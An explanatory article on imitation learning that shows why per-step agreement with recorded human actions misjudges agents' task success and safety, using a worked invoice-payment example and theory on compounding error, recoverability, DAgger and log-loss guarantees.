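# Why per-step agreement with human actions misjudges the competence and safety of imitation-trained agents

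## What per-step agreement measures

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns a skill by copying recorded examples of someone who already has it. The examples usually come from a person, although *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "expert" for any proficient agent. Developers use imitation learning for robot arms, self-driving cars, chess programs that play like people, language models, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. It suits skills that are easier to show than to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

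The recordings, called demonstrations, are sequences of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them. Training turns them into a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The simplest training method is behavior cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as ordinary supervised learning with a loss that measures the gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) sums up what the policy learns as predicting what the demonstrator did next.

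Developers test the policy on demonstrations they kept out of training, because a large network can memorize the ones it trained on. They present each situation in this held-out set to the policy and compare its action with the recorded one. Any score based on this comparison measures per-step agreement. A high score is not enough on its own to show that the agent can do the whole task, or do it safely, though developers often take it as evidence of both.

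### Three scores

Suppose an accountant pays a supplier's invoice through a bank's website in 50 steps, each a click, a key press or some typing. In the formulas below, N is the number of steps in the held-out set, sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the recorded action, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in situation s.

Top-1 match is the share of steps at which the policy's most probable action is the recorded one:

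top-1 match = (number of steps i at which the a with the highest π(a | sᵢ) is aᵢ) / N

An agent that matches the accountant at 49 of the 50 steps has a top-1 match of 98%. Chess researchers call the same quantity move-matching accuracy. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) uses a loose version, type match, and a strict version, exact match, for agents that operate phones.

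Log loss, or cross-entropy, also takes account of how much probability the policy put on the recorded action:

log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A step at which the policy gave the accountant's action a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a step at which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so a lower sum means closer agreement. For policies that output probabilities, behavior cloning minimizes this quantity on the training data, as *Physical AI* notes, so computing it on held-out data takes little extra work.

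Action error applies where actions are numbers, such as steering angles or the joint positions of a robot arm. With âᵢ for the policy's action,

action error = (1/N) Σᵢ |âᵢ − aᵢ|

A policy that steers 3° off at half the steps and exactly right at the rest has an action error of 1.5°. Many researchers square the differences instead, which makes large misses count for more. Cowling also averages over the six joints of the arm and over the several future actions that the policy predicts at once. Some held-out losses don't measure this kind of agreement. A diffusion policy's loss, for instance, measures how well the policy repairs demonstrated actions that the training code has corrupted with noise, so Cowling scored the finished actions separately.

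### Recordings and closed-loop runs

All three are offline scores: the agent never acts. In a closed-loop run it does, and its own actions determine what it faces next. Driving researchers call the two kinds of test open-loop and closed-loop. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of robot policies, sets out the two definitions side by side, and the difference comes down to where the situations come from:

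agreement = average match over situations from the demonstrator's runs

success rate = share of the policy's own runs that complete the task

The offline version is popular for good reasons, mainly that it saves time and money. Every run on a real robot takes minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand, as Cowling points out. By contrast, the code that trains a policy can also compute its held-out loss. Even simulated runs are expensive when a large model does the planning. In *VRBench*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared one offline pass with closed-loop simulation for models that plan a robot arm's movements. The offline pass cut model-access fees by 98.1% and evaluation time by 89.6%. Their score checks whether a plan is valid and does not compare it with a recording, but the savings likewise come from not having to run a robot or a simulation.

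Recordings also make the test repeatable, because every policy faces identical situations. They provide many more situations than live trials do. Cowling's held-out set had 13,372 frames, while most of the policies had only ten runs on the robot, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. Offline tests are also harmless, since an agent that picks the wrong payee in a recording moves no money.

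### Three agents with the same score

Three agents learn the accountant's task, and each has a top-1 match of 98%.

The Tab agent differs from the accountant at only one step, where it moves to the next field with the Tab key instead of the mouse. Both actions lead to the same screen, and the agent always completes the payment.

The wrong-payee agent matches the human action at every step except when choosing which account receives the money. This is a critical step, meaning the action chosen there decides much of the outcome. The agent chooses the wrong account every time, so it never succeeds.

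In a random 2% of situations, spread over all 50 steps, the Cancel agent clicks Cancel, which discards the payment and ends the run. It succeeds only if it avoids this at every step, which has a probability of 0.98^50, or about 0.36.

| Agent | Where it departs from the recording | Top-1 match | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab agent | One step with two equally good actions | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong-payee agent | The critical step | 98% | 0% |
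| Cancel agent | 2% of situations, at random, always fatally | 98% | 36% |

Log loss may not distinguish the three agents either. If each agent gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99 at steps where the agent matches it and 0.01 at steps where the agent does not, all three have a log loss of 0.10.

Improvement in the score is just as hard to interpret. Suppose further training halves each agent's disagreement, bringing all three to 99% agreement. The Tab agent gains nothing, since it already succeeded every time. The Cancel agent's success rate rises from 36% to 61%. The wrong-payee agent now gets the payee right in half of its runs, so its success rate rises from 0% to 50%. The same one-point gain in agreement raises the success rate by 0, 25 or 50 points, depending on which disagreements went away.

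How an agent turns probabilities into actions also matters. An agent that gives the recorded action a 98% probability at every step has a top-1 match of 100%, because the recorded action is always the most probable. But if it samples its actions from those probabilities and every other action is fatal, it succeeds in only 36% of 50-step runs.

Rankings of real agents can also reverse when the test changes. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), agents whose training included interaction did better on scripted test tasks than agents trained by behavior cloning alone, but gave the held-out human actions lower probability.

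### Four gaps between agreement and outcome

Four features of the scoring explain these results: it covers only situations the demonstrator encountered, gives no credit for alternatives to the recorded action, weights every step equally, and treats the demonstrator's actions as correct.

An offline test puts the agent back on the demonstrator's path after every step. In the phone benchmarks, the history given to the agent at each step comes from the reference recording, so a mistake at step 12 doesn't affect step 13. In a closed-loop run, a mistake can affect every later step. A slightly misaligned grasp shifts the cup, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the demonstrations, and the next action is more likely to be wrong. The difference between the recorded situations and those the agent's own actions lead to is called distribution shift. When one mistake leads to others, this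 is called compounding error, and theorists have derived bounds on it that grow with the length of the run. The Cancel agent is a mild case because its error rate stays at 2% until the run ends.

Some failures never appear in any recording. Cowling found robot policies that never moved the arm from its rest position. A held-out set cannot contain that failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Worse, the recordings often begin with a moment of stillness, and on those frames a policy that never moves agrees perfectly with the demonstrator.

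Closed-loop results can be better than the offline score as well as worse. If the bank's website asked for confirmation before discarding a payment, and the Cancel agent always answered no, its success rate would rise from 36% to 100% while its top-1 match stayed at 98%. *CogWAM* (2026), a study of robot policies, similarly points out that action error is the same whether the robot corrects a deviation when it next replans or the deviation grows into a failed grasp.

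The Tab agent loses its two points because per-step agreement counts only one action as right at each step. Scoring this way can also rank a worse policy above a better one. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of screen-operating agents, considers a situation with three possible actions: the demonstrated one, a valid alternative and a bad one. A policy that takes the demonstrated action 60% of the time and the valid alternative 40% would never be wrong. A policy that takes the demonstrated action 70% of the time and the bad one 30% would have higher agreement but fail in three cases out of ten. Some benchmark designers have responded by listing several acceptable actions for each step, as in *OpenCUA* (2025), which helps to the extent that the list is complete.

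When actions are numerical, the same assumption can give a policy that hits an obstacle a better score than one that avoids it. Suppose half of all drivers pass the obstacle by steering 10° left and half by steering 10° right. A policy that always steers right is exactly right half the time and 20° off otherwise, so its average squared error is 200. A policy that steers straight into the obstacle is always 10° off, so its average squared error is 100. *CogWAM* warns that a blend of two workable behaviors can score well while matching neither.

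Per-step agreement weights every step equally, so the wrong-payee agent loses only a fiftieth of its score for an error that decides the whole outcome. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot gripper that moves a bottle. The grasp is brief and needs precision, while the transfer afterwards is long and can follow a higher or lower path without consequence, so most of the measured error comes from the part that matters least. The researchers had an AI agent watch the recordings and mark the critical intervals, such as contact, grasping and fine alignment, and then compared 27 versions of robot policies in simulation. Over whole demonstrations, action error had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the success rate, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Counting only the critical intervals strengthened the correlation to −0.78,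 and further adjustments, mainly to reproduce the way the robot smooths its actions during a run, brought it to −0.87. The recordings therefore held much of the information about success, but averaging over all steps obscured it. The method still requires someone to know which steps are critical, which is easier for a grasp than for a long task that depends on planning or memory.

Finally, demonstrators make mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists imperfect demonstrations among the reasons why a trained agent strays from what the expert intended. Suppose the accountant opened the wrong menu at step 20 and closed it at step 21. An agent that goes straight to the right menu disagrees at step 20, so a flawless agent scores 98%, the same as the three others, while an agent that scores 100% has learned the accountant's mistake. Guan, Liu and colleagues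 (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a logged trajectory shows what one driver did in one stretch of traffic, which may not have been the best choice. They add that even excellent driving can be a poor demonstration if the expert acted on information that the agent's cameras cannot supply.

### Why the best possible match is below 100%

Even a perfect model of human behavior would not reach full agreement, because people in the same situation do different things. If 60 of 100 accountants click on the next field and 40 press Tab, the best prediction is a click, which is right 60% of the time. The highest possible top-1 match is the share of people who choose the most common action, averaged across situations. Log loss likewise cannot fall below the entropy of people's choices, which is 0.67 nats for a 60/40 split.

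Chess databases show how large this effect can be because they contain many games that pass through the same position. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, measured how 1.4 million games divided over the possible next moves after each opening sequence. Their fitted curve has a mean of 2/π, which implies that two games with the same moves so far also share the next move about 64% of the time. The average share of the most popular next move must lie between that figure and its square root, so a perfect forecaster who saw only the moves so far would match the player's next move between 64% and 80% of the time.

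The lowest achievable log loss also changes as openings go in and out of fashion. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), recorded first moves between 1400 and 1800 had an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened with the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy for top-level play was 1.87 bits. A forecaster who knew the exact frequencies would have given the played move a geometric mean probability of 80% in the early period and 27% in the later one.

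Extra information about the person raises the ceiling on agreement. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the Maia chess models, notes that a single prediction per position cannot fit players of all strengths, since stronger and weaker players choose different moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves when given both players' ratings and the recent moves.

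Other kinds of task have the same problem. *ComponentBench* (2026) had three people carry out the same short computer tasks, with a median length of two steps, and any two of them used the same number of steps in only 71% to 84% of cases. Where the counts differ, the recordings cannot match step for step. With robots, Huang and colleagues found that action error predicted success less consistently when different groups of operators recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. A policy can then score worse because it learned a different operator's style. A top-1 match of 57% may therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it, and telling which requires several people's choices in the same situations.

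## Theory: how small errors add up over a run

An agent whose mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations can do worse than the Cancel agent. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a cloned policy's extra loss, compared with the demonstrator's, can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in a run. Theorists call this kind of result a reduction because it reduces a question about acting to one about prediction. If we know how often a policy mispredicts the demonstrator, we can calculate the most it could lose by acting for itself.

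### The first mistake

Let T be the horizon and ε the policy's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the demonstrator in the demonstrator's situations. For an agent that always takes its most probable action, ε is one minus the top-1 match. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator has one fixed action for every situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem as follows:

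cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

The proof depends on when the first mistake happens. Until then, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation where developers measured its error rate. After the mistake, the measured rate no longer applies, and the theorem assumes the worst. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument for a policy that errs with the same probability at every step:

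1. The first mistake falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since t − 1 correct actions must come before it.
2. If the policy never gets back on track, it loses step t and everything after it, which is T − t + 1 steps.
3. Multiplying the two and adding over all t gives the expected loss.

expected steps lost = Σₜ (T − t + 1) ε (1 − ε)^(t−1) = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)^T]/ε

When εT is small, this is close to εT²/2. The square appears because a longer run increases both the chance of a mistake (about εT) and the number of steps that a mistake can spoil (about T/2 on average).

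With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, 63% of runs contain a mistake, and the average run loses 37 steps if the agent never recovers. If the agent repairs every mistake immediately, so that only the step with the mistake is lost, the average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. The agreement score is 99% in both cases.

The effect of run length is clearest at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001, doubling T from 100 to 200 nearly quadruples the loss without repair, from 4.9 to 18.8 steps. With immediate repair, the loss only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 steps. At ε = 0.01, doubling T roughly triples the loss without repair, from 37 to 114 steps. The increase is smaller because many of the 100-step runs already fail early, and a run cannot lose more steps than it has.

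If a single mistake is enough to fail a run, then at ε = 0.001, doubling T from 100 to 200 raises the failure rate from 9.5% to 18.1%, roughly in proportion to the length. Growth with the square of T applies to losses that build up step by step, such as time spent off the road.

The theorem's bound is T²ε rather than half that because real error rates differ from step to step. If the rates average ε, they add up to Tε over the run, so the probability that the policy has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε. Each of the T steps is lost with at most that probability, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. In a 100-step run, a policy that always gets the first step wrong and matches the demonstrator at the other 99 has 99% agreement, but if the first mistake is irreparable, it reaches the bound by losing all 100 steps. In Ross and Bagnell's example showing that the bound is tight, the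 policy likewise loses the whole run, with probability Tε.

Partial repair gives results in between. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. The formula for its mistakes matches a case where a slip flips a yes-or-no answer, which then stays flipped until the next slip. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the program makes 28.7 mistakes on average.

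All of this counts exact matches. It does not carry over to action error on continuous controls, where small deviations can grow exponentially.

### Recoverability

In most tasks, not every mistake ruins the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues describe how forgiving a task is with a number u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over at the next step. An accountant who takes over and finds the wrong menu open can close it and carry on, so the mistake adds about two steps. If the agent has sent money to the wrong account, the accountant may be unable to get it back, and u can be as large as the rest of the run. Theorists call a task recoverable when u is small. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes this constant intuitively as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake, and builds its guarantees on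 it.

Recoverability leads to a better bound, though with a different error rate. Let ε′ be how often the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε′

The proof considers runs in which the policy acts first and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later gives the policy one more action. If the demonstrator would have chosen the same action, the cost doesn't change; otherwise it rises by at most u. It takes T such moves to get from full demonstrator control to full policy control, and the probability of disagreement averages ε′ over them, so the total extra cost is at most uTε′. With T = 100, u = 5 and ε′ = 0.01, that is 5 steps.

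A held-out set measures ε, not ε′, and the two can differ greatly. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car learning when to brake. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so a policy can match almost every action by repeating the previous one. On the road, if the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, because it never learned what to do after a wrong decision to brake. A human driver would recover by releasing the pedal, so u is small. Recoverability describes what the demonstrator could do after a mistake, and the agent may not be able to do the same.

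An offline score is more informative when the demonstrations cover the situations the agent will reach. If no situation is more than C times as common in the agent's runs as in the demonstrator's, then ε′ is at most Cε. Spencer and colleagues use this to show that cloning does worse than the demonstrator by at most uTCε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 5 and C = 3, the first bound is 1.5 steps and the second is 10. They call this case, where C is finite, the Goldilocks regime, and suspect that many practical problems belong to it. In their hard regime, the policy cannot represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly and reaches situations the demonstrator never enters, so C is infinite and only the T²ε bound applies. In the easy regime, the policy can represent that behavior exactly, and enough data brings ε to zero. They found that the benchmarks common at the time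 were in the easy regime and that plain behavior cloning solved them, which made them poor tests for compounding error.

### DAgger

If the trouble is that demonstrations lack the agent's own situations, an obvious remedy is to collect those situations and ask the expert about them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
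2. Let the current policy act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, especially in early rounds, when a poor policy acting alone would spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach. The expert provides every label, even when the policy chooses the action taken.

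After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the situations gathered over the N rounds. It may be higher than the ε of ordinary cloning, because the agent's situations are more varied and sometimes stranger. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks don't have. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with u²T².

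In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple linear controller was trained to steer around a floating track using a person's demonstrations. Cloning didn't improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained almost no examples of returning to the middle of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, and never fell off after 15.

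In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed how to get free. DAgger put the player in that position during training, and the expert's labels taught it to jump. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger helped much less on a handwriting task, where each predicted letter helps to predict the next. It raised the share of correct characters from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the input in that task is the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes can't alter.

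These comparisons don't show whether DAgger helps because of where the labels come from or because there are more of them. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations separately in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. Their robot pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, and it learns from a simulated teacher that had access to every object's position. They trained one policy on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs and another on the same number from situations the learner had reached. The first succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated test scenes and the second in 87.8%. With 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs, the first policy still reached only 78.8%. Successful runs of the full system took about 15 pushes, so errors can evidently compound even over short runs.

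When DAgger fails to help, compounding error may not be the problem. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports that cloned agents had 0% accuracy on two animal-tracking tasks, both before and after further training on 50 DAgger runs per task. The researchers concluded that the tasks were too hard for the agent. That is plausible, but 50 runs is a small number, and an agent that never places a marker gives the expert few useful situations to correct.

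#### The cost of asking

DAgger needs an expert who remains available and can say what they would do in situations they didn't create. This is easy when the expert is a program, as in the Mario and robot studies, but it can be very hard for people. Spencer and colleagues point out that the person has to supply quick control inputs without feeling their effect, like a driver turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), the system can start to oscillate when control passes back and forth between the person and the policy. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back. This often works well, but long stretches of human control can take the system away from the situations the policy would have reached, which are the ones the training is meant to cover. Letting an unfinished agent act can also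 cause harm. The risk is small in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track is returned to the middle, but a payment agent needs a test copy of the bank's systems to train safely.

Labels are more likely to be worth the effort on less forgiving tasks. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures that effort per labeled situation instead of per run. Its method, a variant of DAgger, asks for one label from each run. If the policy class contains the expert's policy and the expert is deterministic, the method has a better guarantee than cloning as long as a label takes well under R/u times as much effort as a recorded step, where R is the highest total reward for a run. With R = 100 and u = 5, that means well under 20 times as much. In four simulated movement tasks with 1,000 steps per run, the method matched or beat cloning on several with half as many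 labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Interaction is not always worthwhile. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) notes that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately, a result based on guarantees for log loss. When the networks were too small to do this, the paper found an advantage for a method that combined interaction with an estimate of how good each action is. The same contrast between linear and squared growth appears in language-model training. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) derive both as ends of a scale that runs from minimally correcting the model's own attempts to replacing them completely.

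### When the squared horizon is unavoidable

The T²ε theorem applies to a policy with a given error rate and does not show whether training would ever produce a policy that loses so much. Rajaraman and colleagues show that behavior cloning loses nothing after a single demonstration on the example that Ross and Bagnell used. They therefore asked the harder question of how well any learning method can do given n demonstrations.

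Their answer is that for every method there is a task on which the expected loss is at least of the order of

min(T, |S|T²/n)

where |S| is the number of possible situations. Behavior cloning achieves the same order when the demonstrator is deterministic, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. To keep the expected number of lost steps constant when T doubles, a developer would need four times as many demonstrations, each twice as long.

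In the task behind this result, any wrong action leads to a dead end, where the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. Each correct action leads to a new situation drawn at random. Many of the situations are rare, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1), so there is about a 37% chance that none of the n demonstrations shows a given one at a given step. The agent has to guess when it meets a situation that no demonstration showed at that step, so its error rate is proportional to |S|/n. The result then follows from the first-mistake argument.

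The lower bound still holds if the agent can query the expert during its n runs, as in DAgger. After a wrong action, the agent is in the dead end, where further queries teach it nothing useful. It therefore learns the most from a run by following the expert at every step, which is equivalent to recording another demonstration.

The squared horizon therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The dead end is permanent, even for the expert.
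- Knowing the right action in one situation reveals nothing about any other, as if the agent were filling in a table.
- The expert's rule may change from step to step, so an example from step 3 is no help at step 4.
- The agent doesn't know in advance what its actions will lead to. With an exact model of the task, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss to the order of |S|T^1.5/n for a deterministic expert.

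A year later, some of the same researchers called the dead-end task pathological, since drivers and other experts can usually recover from a local mistake. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) kept the table-like setting but required the task to be recoverable. An agent that can question the expert can then limit its loss to about u|S|T/n. For an agent that learns from recordings alone, the worst case remains |S|T²/n. The expert knows how to recover but never needed to while being recorded, so the recordings don't show how. This explains why DAgger can help so much on a racetrack even though it is no better than cloning in the dead-end task.

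Relaxing the second and third assumptions also slows the growth of the loss. If the expert applies a single linear rule to known features of the situation at every step, the 2021 paper gives a method that uses only recordings and whose loss grows in proportion to T. Large neural networks also generalize across situations, so the table-like worst case is probably too pessimistic for them, though the theorem doesn't show by how much.

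### What one agreement figure allows

T²ε is a worst case, so an agent with a given agreement score could have any loss between zero and that bound. The cases below all have a horizon of 100 steps and 99% agreement in the situations the demonstrator encountered.

| What the 1% of disagreement consists of | Average steps lost |
|---|---|
| Equally good alternatives | 0 |
| Slips that cost one step each | 1 |
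| Slips that reverse a yes-or-no output until the next slip | 28.7 |
| Evenly spread slips that ruin the rest of the run | 37.2 |
| A fatal first step in every run | 100 |

The bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, because T²ε is then at least T, the number of steps in the run. For the 50-step payment task, that happens at 98% agreement, the score of the Tab, wrong-payee and Cancel agents. For the bound to guarantee that no more than 5% of a run is lost, agreement must be at least 99.95% for a 100-step run and 99.995% for a 1,000-step run. To be 95% confident that agreement is at least 99.995%, a developer would need to test about 60,000 independent held-out steps and find no mismatches.

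Agents usually can't reach such scores because people vary in how they act, and counting that variation as error makes the bound useless. If accountants are split 60/40 between clicking and pressing Tab, an agent that reproduces those proportions will match a randomly chosen accountant only 52% of the time. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by replacing ε with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's and the demonstrator's probabilities for each action. This distance is zero for the agent in the example, so the bound on its loss is also zero. But a recording usually shows only one choice per situation, so developers can't calculate the distance directly from it.

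A more informative score would compare the agent with the expert in situations from the agent's own runs. This would estimate ε′, and so give a bound that grows with T instead of T² when u is small. The expert could label just one randomly chosen situation from each of several hundred runs, and the estimate would still be unbiased as long as the developer kept those labels out of training. The developer would still have to find u separately, because it depends on how much damage a wrong action does, not just on how often the agent and expert disagree.

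## Theory: when errors stay small and when they grow exponentially

The T²ε bound takes a policy's error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes how training produces the policy. If developers train on log loss, and the demonstrator's policy is among those that training can choose from, the guarantee for a pass-or-fail task does not depend on the horizon. Without the second condition, the guarantee does depend on the horizon. When actions are numbers, small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

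### Log loss and whole runs

Foster and colleagues treat a whole run as a single outcome. The demonstrator produces each possible run with some probability P(run), and the policy produces it with probability Q(run). The squared Hellinger distance measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are:

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

The sum covers all possible runs. D² is 0 if the policy produces every run exactly as often as the demonstrator does, and 2 if they have no runs in common. Suppose a task always starts the same way and responds predictably, and the demonstrator always does it the same way. A policy that reproduces this one run with probability p has D² = 2 − 2√p. For the Cancel agent, which completes the 50-step payment 36% of the time, D² is 0.79.

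Log loss suits this comparison because probabilities multiply. The probability that a policy takes all the recorded actions in a run is the product of its probabilities at each step, so its log losses over the run add up to minus the logarithm of that product. The policy with the lowest log loss on the training data is therefore the one that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and standard results show how fast it approaches the truth. With |Π| candidate policies and n recorded runs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

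D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations,

D² ≤ 2 × ln(20,000,000) / 1,000 = 2 × 16.8 / 1,000 ≈ 0.034

In the predictable task above, this means the policy departs from the demonstrator's run at most 3.3% of the time. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this bound. A million times as many candidates would raise it only from 3.3% to 6.1%.

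If the demonstrator has one fixed action for every situation, the distance also limits the loss of reward:

loss of reward ≤ 4R × D²

Here R is the highest total reward for a run. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1, and the policy's success rate is at most 13.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the run has 50 steps or 5,000. If each step can earn a point, R equals T. The policy then scores at most 13 points below the demonstrator in a 100-step run and 134 below in a 1,000-step run, so the maximum loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

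As in the T²ε proof, the policy and the demonstrator follow the same run until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same in the demonstrator's runs as in the policy's own, so measuring it on recordings also gives its value in closed-loop runs. This removes the gap between ε and ε′. After a disagreement, the policy can lose at most R.

The same reasoning converts held-out log loss into a bound on how many whole runs depart from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's actions are fixed and a policy that samples its actions has an average log loss of L, it departs from the demonstrator in at most 1 − e^(−TL) of its T-step runs. With L = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 9.5%. For the Tab, wrong-payee and Cancel agents, which all have a log loss of 0.10, the bound over 50 steps is 99%, which is too loose to be useful. The bound is harder to apply when the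 demonstrators are people, because variation in their choices also adds to the log loss.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The number of candidate policies must not grow with the horizon. A network that uses the same weights at every step meets this condition. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, with a million candidates for each, then ln |Π| for a 100-step run is about 1,382. The bound on D² is then 2.8, which is more than the largest value D² can take. So the result doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, who found that error can grow with the square of the horizon when the expert's rule can change from step to step.

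Counting candidates also gives useless numbers for large networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the formula would require over 600 million demonstrations to lower the bound to 0.034. Versions for infinite classes replace the count with a finer measure of complexity. For a linear policy with d features, for example, D² shrinks roughly as d/n. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how loss scales with run length than about how much a particular network will lose.

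If the demonstrator's choices vary, Foster and colleagues add a term, √(6σ²D²), in which σ² measures how much those choices affect the reward the demonstrator can expect. Varying between the click and the Tab key adds nothing to σ², because both lead to the same screen. A person who works in many ways but always succeeds also has a σ² of 0, because σ² cannot exceed the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. For someone who succeeds in 90% of runs, σ² can be as high as 0.09. With the earlier D² of 0.034, the extra term alone allows a loss of 13 percentage points, and halving that loss takes four times as many demonstrations.

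To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy other networks of the same design, which guaranteed that the copy could represent the demonstrator's policy. They adjusted the rewards so that longer runs didn't have more reward to lose. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the reward lost by copying didn't rise significantly as runs got longer. It did rise in a task where the agent had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. In that task, the demonstrator's weights also grew as the sequences got longer, which suggests that longer sequences needed a more complicated policy. All of these tests were favorable to imitation because a network is easier to copy than a person.

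The researchers also constructed a two-step task that an agent can solve without matching the expert closely. The expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a simple second action repairs any mistake. DAgger can learn this repair, so it solves the task in a few runs. A method restricted to recordings and to the given class of policies may need an enormous number of recordings.

### When no candidate policy matches the demonstrator

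An agent often can't copy its demonstrator exactly because it has less information. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied this problem with simulated walking bodies. An expert program had access to the exact state of the body, including its velocity, while the student had only the last few camera images. Even a perfect student would sometimes have to guess the state. The researchers' measure of this uncertainty, decodability error, is the average probability that the most likely state is the wrong one. They proved that some policy available to the student loses no more than

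2 × (decodability error, added up over all steps)

as a share of the maximum reward. If the best guess is wrong 0.1% of the time at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 20%. At 0.5%, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. More demonstrations don't reduce this uncertainty, because the images lack the information.

How much this matters depends on how predictable the body's movements are. If they are predictable, a student that has worked out the state can keep track of it from then on, but random movements introduce new uncertainty at every step. In Song and colleagues' experiments, students that copied an expert did worse relative to students that learned by trial and error as motor noise increased. The researchers also found that a student could predict an expert's actions more accurately, and perform better, when the expert had been trained with extra motor noise rather than for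 the actual conditions.

Training on log loss can make the problem worse. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, it can select one whose squared distance from the demonstrator is about T times that of the best candidate.

For example, suppose training can produce one of two invoice-paying agents, both of which sample their actions. The rare-invoice agent copies the accountant perfectly on 99% of invoices. On the remaining 1%, which are of an unusual type, it gives the accountant's action a probability of only 1% at every step. The 96% agent gives the accountant's action a probability of 96% at every step of every invoice.

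| Agent | Log loss per step | Share of 10-step runs reproduced | Share of 100-step runs reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-invoice agent | 0.046 | 99% | 99% |
| 96% agent | 0.041 | 66% | 1.7% |

The 96% agent has the lower log loss at both lengths, so training would favor it. It also has the higher top-1 match (100% against 99%). Yet on long invoices it almost never reproduces everything the accountant did. It would do better by always taking its most probable action, but only because that action is always right in this example.

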